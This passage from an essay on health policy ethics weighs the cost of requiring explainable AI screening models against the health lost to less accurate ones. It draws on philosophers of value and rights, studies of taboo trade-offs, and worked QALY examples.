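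The price depends mainly on how the law defines an adequate explanation. Suppose a programme could rerun the opaque model with corrected inputs and answer people's questions about the results for £200,000 a year. Suppose also, as before, that either model costs £8 million a year more than usual care.

| What the law requires | Best option that complies | Yearly cost of complying | Implied price per person |
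|---|---|---|---|
| An account of what would have changed the result | Opaque model, with the extra service | £200,000 | £2 |
| A calculation that a person can follow | Interpretable model | 40 QALYs | £12 |
| A calculation that a person can follow, where no interpretable model can do the task | Usual care | 440 QALYs, less £8 million saved | £52 |

The second and third rows apply the same rule. A legislature that passes it for all screening will pay £12 in one programme and £52 in another, although people in both get the same protection. Legislators who think only about the principle may not notice the difference in cost.

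A requirement can have an implied price and still be reasonable. If nurses spent five minutes discussing the risks of screening with each of the 100,000 people, at £80 an hour, the conversations would cost about £667,000 a year, or £6.67 per person. The same money would gain about 22 QALYs elsewhere at £30,000 per QALY, but few people would abolish informed consent for that reason.

### When the loss becomes very large

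Defenders of rights sometimes reply that rights shouldn't depend on this calculation. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps" over ordinary arguments about the general good. People keep promises without first working out what they are worth, and a court can protect a patient's right to decide without putting a figure on dignity. This fairly describes how people reason in most cases, and reasoning this way saves them from reopening the question each time.

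Choosing the interpretable model is harder to accept when the loss is very large. Suppose the disease is usually fatal and finding a case gains 20 QALYs instead of 0.8. The interpretable model still misses 50 more people a year, but the loss is now 1,000 QALYs, or £300 per person screened. A defender who still insists on the interpretable model is consistent, but would have to tell fifty families a year that other people's ability to follow a calculation took priority. Most defenders would probably abandon the model if the loss were large enough.

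Threshold views accept this. They hold that a right overrides other considerations until the cost of respecting it becomes extreme, and then yields. Robert Nozick, a strong defender of rights, left open in 1974 whether they hold even against "catastrophic moral horror". The legal philosopher Michael Moore compared the threshold to a dam, which holds back rising water completely until the water reaches the top. For the two screening models, a threshold of T QALYs a year gives this rule:

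use the interpretable model if H(opaque) − H(interpretable) ≤ T

If T is 100, the requirement applies at the original gap of 40 QALYs but not at the gap of 1,000. But 100 QALYs are worth £30 per person screened, so an analyst who valued the explanation at £30 per person would make the same choices as the threshold rule. In a single programme with two models that cost the same, the threshold is therefore equivalent to a price.

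The two differ when the size of the programme changes. Three regions that each screen 100,000 people would lose 40 QALYs apiece and keep the interpretable model. If they merged, the combined loss would be 120 QALYs and the requirement would be overridden, although each person invited would face the same risk and receive the same explanation as before. Expressing the threshold per person removes this oddity, but it also makes the threshold equivalent to a price.

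Larry Alexander, another legal philosopher, objects that any particular threshold is arbitrary. With T at 100, the programme may use the opaque model only if it finds more than 125 extra cases, so the 126th patient determines whether the other 125 count at all. Defenders can answer that many sensible rules have blurred edges, and that officials could deliberate case by case near the limit. Consent law allows this kind of judgement when it lets doctors withhold information that would be "seriously detrimental" to a patient. But even a blurred threshold implies an approximate number of extra cases that would justify using the opaque model, and people who design models need to know roughly what that number is.

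Another defence of the interpretable model avoids totals. Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, compare what each individual stands to lose, one person at a time. A person whose disease goes undetected loses nine and a half months of healthy life on average, while a person without an explanation loses the reasons for a result. This comparison favours the opaque model even if that model finds the disease in only five more people. The result changes if we compare people's prospects before screening, when each faces an average loss of three and a half hours. That loss seems small enough for a right to override, but anyone who uses this argument is already weighing the explanation against an average amount of health.

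Setting more than one condition creates a further difficulty. Evite and colleagues interviewed twenty finance professionals in 2025, including executives, developers and regulators. The interviewees treated accuracy and legal compliance as prerequisites, and regarded a system that lacked either as a liability, however transparent it was. Speed and cost then determined what was practical, and ease of understanding affected whether staff would trust and use the system. The interviews show only how people describe their choices. A hospital might likewise require a model that finds at least 85% of cases and that people can follow. Neither model in the screening example meets both conditions, so the hospital has to relax one, and the conditions don't determine which.

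## Arguments about putting a price on explicability

A hospital may have to choose between a model that detects 85% of cases and one whose calculations people can follow. It could choose by deciding how many missed cases an explanation is worth. Some philosophers think this question has no answer, or that a decent institution shouldn't ask it. Economists tend to reply that the hospital answers it whichever model it picks.

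### Dignity and price

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), wrote that everything in an ideal moral community "has either a price or a dignity". A thing has a price if something else can replace it, as money for a new coat can make up for a lost one. A thing with dignity has no equivalent. Kant thought that only morality and human beings have dignity, and that human beings have it because they are capable of morality. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, argues that this dignity is a status, not a very large amount of value. If so, it makes no sense to ask how many other goods would outweigh it.

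A Kantian critic of the opaque screening model could say that a programme treats a woman as an object if it sorts her by a calculation that nobody can explain to her. On this view, finding disease in other people can't make up for that, because she isn't interchangeable with them.

This argument has force against some policies. A programme that withheld reasons in order to reduce complaints would be exploiting people's ignorance, and the savings wouldn't excuse it. But dignity belongs to people, not explanations, so the critic still has to show that the opaque model disrespects the woman, who chose to attend, can ask how often the model is wrong, and knows which consultant answers for the result. The fifty extra people whose disease the interpretable model misses have the same dignity as she does. Kant's contrast forbids the programme to treat any of them as expendable, but it doesn't determine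 which model to use.

### Different ways of valuing

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that people value things in different ways, such as respect, love or admiration, and not just to different degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes one of her examples, in which a woman can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. The woman would normally ask what she owes her mother and her friend, and would not need a figure for their overall value. The people running a screening programme could likewise ask what they owe those they invite, and conclude that they owe them competent detection and honest reasons.

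The programme then has to decide how good detection must be to count as competent. If it owes people 85% detection, the interpretable model falls short, but if it owes them 80%, both models are good enough. The philosopher Ruth Chang replies to Anderson that people sometimes have to compare goods that Anderson sees no reason to compare. Choosing between two screening models for one contract seems to be such a case.

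According to Pomona College's *Anderson's criticism of markets*, Anderson also holds that selling some things can make it impossible to value them in other ways. This is a good objection to charging patients £12 for an explanation, which would turn something the programme owes everyone into an optional extra. It is a weaker objection to the £12 in an analyst's calculation, which nobody pays and which measures how much health other people lose.

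Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, considered how married people would react if offered a large sum to leave their spouses for a month. Most would be indignant. Raz thought that refusing to compare the value of companionship with that of money is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. He didn't conclude that companionship is worth more than money. He thought a person who takes the money has chosen a kind of life without that relationship, and isn't reasoning badly.

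Patients may feel much the same about a doctor who works out whether a question is worth five minutes before answering it. But whoever decides how many doctors to employ has to consider how long doctors spend with each patient, and patients rarely object to that. Raz's argument is therefore more convincing about how a doctor should deal with a patient than about how to set a budget.

### Options that no single scale can rank

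In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang separates two ideas that people often confuse. Two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures both, and incomparable if no comparison holds between them. Giving a bonus to Oxfam may be morally better than spending it on a car, even though no unit measures the value of both. Chang thinks cost-benefit analysis wrongly assumes a common unit and is at best a crude rule of thumb.

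Ruth Chang's argument can be applied to a committee that finds neither screening model better overall. If the two were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it the better model, so the committee would have to choose the opaque model if that model found 851 people instead of 850. Few members would change their minds over one person, so the models can't have been exactly equal. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument. Chang concludes that options like these are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that ethics, law and economics all wrongly assume there are only three.

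Other philosophers accept the example but explain it differently. John Broome thinks that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so it can be indeterminate which model is better. Others think that one model is better but the committee doesn't know enough to tell which.

A single price rules out parity. If an explanation is worth exactly £12, the two models tie at a gap of 40 QALYs, and the 851st person makes the opaque one better. *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability* (Herlitz, 2025) raises the same objection to the QALY. Because the QALY gives every benefit a number, some exact number of cured headaches must be as good as saving a life, and curing one more must be better. If this is a reason not to price explanations, it also counts against adding up different kinds of health.

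Parity doesn't make every choice acceptable, however. Most people would probably choose the interpretable model if it missed one extra case among 100,000 people, and the opaque model if the interpretable one missed 500 more. Suppose the models are on a par when the difference is between 10 and 100 cases. The price of an explanation is then a range, from 8 to 80 QALYs in total, or £2.40 to £24 per person screened, and the models in the example fall inside it.

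A programme inside the range still has to choose. *Indeterminacy and the principle of need* (Herlitz 2016) examines a similar gap in the principle that care should go to those who need it most, and considers three ways to fill it: adding further principles, imposing a precise answer, or leaving the decision to officials. Setting a price is a way of imposing a precise answer. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, argues that tossing a coin isn't an acceptable way to choose between options on a par. She thinks people can instead commit themselves to one option, which gives them a reason to stick with it. A health service might commit itself in this way to giving reasons, but the commitment would also affect the fifty people whose disease it missed.

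### Taboo trade-offs

Many people object to such comparisons without relying on any theory of value. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues studied these reactions in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). They call a value sacred if a community treats it as too important to compare with ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money, while a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as one life against another.

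In the first experiment, 127 students from campus political groups judged five ordinary purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and nine trades that American law forbids or restricts, such as buying votes, organs or the right to adopt a child. Outrage, measured on seven-point scales, averaged 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the forbidden or restricted trades. Libertarians reported little outrage at either, but the analysis included only 12 of them.

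The second experiment is closer to screening. Tetlock and colleagues gave 228 people a story about Robert, a hospital director who can pay for a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old. In one version, the $1 million it costs could go on better equipment and on salaries to recruit talented doctors. In the other, there is only one liver, and another sick boy needs it. Robert decides either quickly or after much thought, and Johnny either gets the transplant or doesn't. Average outrage at Robert, from 1 to 7, was as follows:

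| What Robert weighs against Johnny's life | Decides quickly | Decides after much thought |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for other hospital needs | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Another boy's life | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People thought better of Robert when he agonised over which of two children to save, but worse of him when he agonised over whether to save a child or money. They disapproved of his hesitation over money even when he made the choice they wanted. Outrage averaged 1.51 when he quickly chose to save Johnny, and about 3.4 when he made the same choice slowly.

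These reactions may contain some insight. People judge character by what someone finds difficult, and a director who hesitates between a child and the furniture reveals something about his own. Raz makes a similar point about companionship.

But the hospital's alternative was to spend the $1 million on better equipment and better doctors, which would also save patients. The story doesn't mention those patients, so Tetlock and colleagues' two versions differ partly in whether the reader can see who else would suffer. Outrage also varied with political group, and it measures how strongly people object, not whether they are right. The experiments didn't test whether people would still be outraged after learning who would lose if Robert spent the money on Johnny, so they can't show whether the outrage reflects insight or discomfort.

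*What's bad is easy* notes that people who refuse to make a trade-off in a survey may be exercising a right not to answer, or may be reacting to a badly worded question. A survey on explanations should therefore let people refuse and then ask them why.

Describing the screening choice as "£12 for an explanation" invites the same reaction as Robert's budget. It is more accurate to describe it as a choice between detecting disease in fifty more people and letting 100,000 people follow how their results were reached. That description also makes it look closer to a tragic choice, but some readers will then be outraged instead that disease would go undetected so that people can follow a calculation.

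### The case for pricing

A health service can't avoid the trade-off by refusing to discuss it. *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* makes this argument about the risk of death. Governments have limited money and many uses for it, so they put a finite value on reducing a risk, whether or not they say so. Some opponents of pricing accept part of this argument. In *Extending life for people with a terminal illness*, a study of the public's views, one group held that life is precious and that cost-effectiveness shouldn't be the main basis for funding decisions, but one member added that "we cannot completely ignore cost".

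A single decision sets only a lower or upper limit on the implied price of explicability. Choosing the interpretable model when the performance gap is 40 QALYs implies a price of at least £12 per person. If a similar programme chooses the opaque model when the gap is 70 QALYs, the price is at most £21. Both limits depend on the monetary value of a QALY, which is uncertain. Groot and Maassen van den Brink (2008), in *The value of health*, estimated from Dutch data that a QALY is worth between €20,000 and €90,000, so the 40-QALY gap would be worth between €8 and €36 per person.

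Unstated prices can easily conflict. Suppose two regions each screen 100,000 people. In the north, the opaque model would gain 10 more QALYs a year than the interpretable one, and the programme chooses the opaque model. In the south, the opaque model would gain 70 more, and the programme chooses the interpretable one. Both gaps are within the range where the models might be on a par, so each region can defend its decision. But if each region had made the opposite choice, 100,000 people would still have an explanation, and the country would gain 60 more QALYs a year by finding disease in 75 more people. Herlitz calls this kind of loss value leakage.

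This seems the best argument for pricing, because it works even if explanations and health have no common unit. Someone who accepts Raz's and Chang's views on value can still see that the swap would help. But the argument supports only consistency. Any fixed limit between £3 and £21 would have prevented the loss, and the argument gives no reason to prefer £5 to £20. It also assumes that explanations matter equally in both regions, which might be wrong if one region were screening for a disease that carries a stigma.

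Stating a price also makes it harder to overlook the people whose health suffers when a programme chooses an interpretable model. A woman who can't get reasons for her result knows it and can complain, but the fifty extra people whose disease the interpretable model misses don't know that another model would have found it. They are anonymous partly because nobody looks for them. When someone later falls ill, the programme could run her stored records through the opaque model and tell her whether that model would have referred her. Officials who choose the interpretable model should have a justification they would be willing to give her.

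### Did the price decide the choice?

A decision can imply a price for explicability even if nobody based the decision on that price. Suppose a hospital picks the interpretable model because the opaque model's manufacturer is about to go bankrupt. The hospital gives up £12 worth of health per person, but it may place no value on explanations.

An observer could treat the £12 as the hospital's own valuation only if they knew that staff had measured the gap, could have bought the other model, saw no other relevant difference between the two, and would have chosen differently if the gap had been large enough. Raz's married person who turns down £10,000 might also turn down £1 million. The first refusal implies a value of at least £10,000, but that is a poor description of someone who wasn't considering offers.

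So critics are right that an implied price can misrepresent what a decision meant, as Bayefsky argued about dignity. But the fifty people lose the same amount of health whatever the hospital's motive, and an auditor can use the £12 to report that loss. It would be a mistake to use the figure as evidence of what the public thinks explanations are worth, or to apply it to another decision. To learn more about the motive, the auditor could ask whether the hospital would choose the same model if it missed 100 more people, or 500. If the hospital names a gap at which it would switch, it has a price, much as a right with a threshold gives way once enough is at stake.

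### Who bears the loss

Averages can hide the fact that some people gain the explanation while others lose most of the health. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 people with the disease are among the 20,000 oldest people screened. The interpretable model then misses 40 extra cases among them and 10 among the other 80,000. Suppose also that each of the 100,000 would give up £15 worth of health for the explanation:

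| Group | People screened | Extra cases missed | Loss per person | Value of explanation | Net effect per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 20,000 | 40 | £48 | £15 | −£33 |
| Younger | 80,000 | 10 | £3 | £15 | +£12 |

The average loss is still £12, so a survey that found an average value of £15 would favour the interpretable model, and so would a vote in which everyone followed their own interest. Each older person would then be £33 worse off. The younger people can consent only to their own risk, so their consent can't make the loss acceptable to the older people.

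A health service often lets some people lose so that others gain more, and it may be entitled to. But it then needs a justification it can give to the older group, who lose here, for example that they benefit from other parts of the same system. People's desire for explanations isn't enough, because the people who want them are mostly not the ones who lose.

Some of the people who lose out may not have been screened at all. If the disease is infectious, people whose infections the programme misses may infect others. If late diagnosis makes treatment more expensive, the extra money comes out of other patients' care.

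### Letting each person choose

A programme could avoid much of this by letting each person choose a model. *Individualized Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Ioannidis and Garber, 2011) points out that a cost-effectiveness ratio calculated for a population can fit individuals badly, because they differ in their priorities, attitudes to risk and expected outcomes. If a woman with a 0.2% chance of having the disease chooses the interpretable model, her risk of a missed diagnosis rises by 1 in 10,000. For a woman with a 5% chance, it rises by 1 in 400. Valued at NICE's upper HealthTech threshold, the expected health loss for the same explanation is £2.40 for the first woman and £60 for the second.

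She therefore needs an estimate of her own risk before she can choose sensibly, and the opaque model estimates it better. Her age and family history would give a rough figure, probably good enough to tell £2.40 from £60.

Individual choice is a fair solution when the chooser bears nearly all of the loss, understands it, has time to decide, and can pick either model without losing other care. Screening for a non-infectious disease could meet these conditions. An unconscious stroke patient can't choose, and one kidney patient can't choose the rule for a shared queue. If the disease is infectious, a programme could reasonably refuse to offer the choice.

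Most people invited to screening would probably leave the choice of model to the programme, so the programme would still need a default. The opaque model seems the better default when it is more accurate. Someone who later wants to follow the calculation can ask for a second result from the interpretable model, but someone whose disease is missed may find out too late for treatment to help.

### Five tests for a defensible trade

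These arguments suggest five conditions that a trade between explanation and health should meet. The conditions concern how a programme makes the trade, so in principle it could meet all five with either model.

Each benefit should count only once. Otherwise the explanation's value depends on how many headings it appears under, and the same reason counts twice against the people who lose health.

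Decision-makers who choose an explainable system over a more effective one should publish the resulting loss, in people as well as money, broken down by group. The people who bear the loss usually don't know who they are, so if officials don't report it, nobody will. Officials also have a motive to stay silent. In a study by Tetlock and colleagues, participants thought worse of Robert, a fictional hospital administrator, for visibly weighing a life against a budget. Publication should therefore be a rule. A committee can follow it without putting a price on dignity, for example by reporting 400 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) with an explanation and 440 without one.

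Explicability should have a similar price in similar cases, because inconsistent choices waste health without giving more people explanations. A programme may depart from an earlier price if it can identify a relevant difference, such as a disease that carries a stigma. The same rule applies to explanations from doctors and from models.

The price should come from people entitled to set it. If a range of prices is reasonable, the facts don't determine which one to use, so it matters who chooses. Each patient is entitled to decide about her own risk. For risks that people share, the best candidates are public bodies accountable to those who bear the loss. A developer who sets a penalty for complexity during training isn't entitled to set the price, and neither is an analyst who picks a convenient weight.

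A programme should revise the price it puts on explicability, or its choice of model, if new evidence warrants it. Opaque models improve, interpretable ones catch up, and people may not read the explanations. The programme should set a review date and collect the data it will need by then. It should reverse its decision because the evidence has changed, not because a new government dislikes the previous one's reasons.

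The table applies these tests to each method as agencies and researchers normally use it:

| Method | Counted once | Loss shown | Like prices | Set by people entitled to | Open to new evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health measures that include explanation | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Survey error is larger than the 0.0004 QALYs at stake, so chance may set the price instead of the public. |
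| Weights on health gains | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | A weight of 1.2 values the same explanation at £6 per person for one disease and £60 for another. |
| Committee judgement | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | NICE doesn't require a committee to say how many QALYs it gave up. |
| Surveys | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | The average may come mostly from people at low risk, while people at high risk bear most of the loss. |
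| Break-even analysis | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Officials judge whether £12 or £600 is plausible, often without asking the people who would bear the loss. |
| Legal requirements | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | The same rule costs £12 per person where an interpretable model exists and £52 where none does. |

Some of these ratings are open to dispute. Defenders of rights would say that a law treats like cases alike if it gives everyone the same protection, whatever the consequences. That is a reasonable account of equality, but the rule leads the first programme to miss 50 more people a year than the opaque model would, and the second to miss 550. Surveys are rated "partly" on whether they show the loss because some, like the Danish one, leave out systems that perform worse than a doctor.

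Some failures are also much easier to fix than others. A committee could repair its failure by adding one number to its published reasons, but no choice of weight would make a multiplier on health gains produce similar prices.
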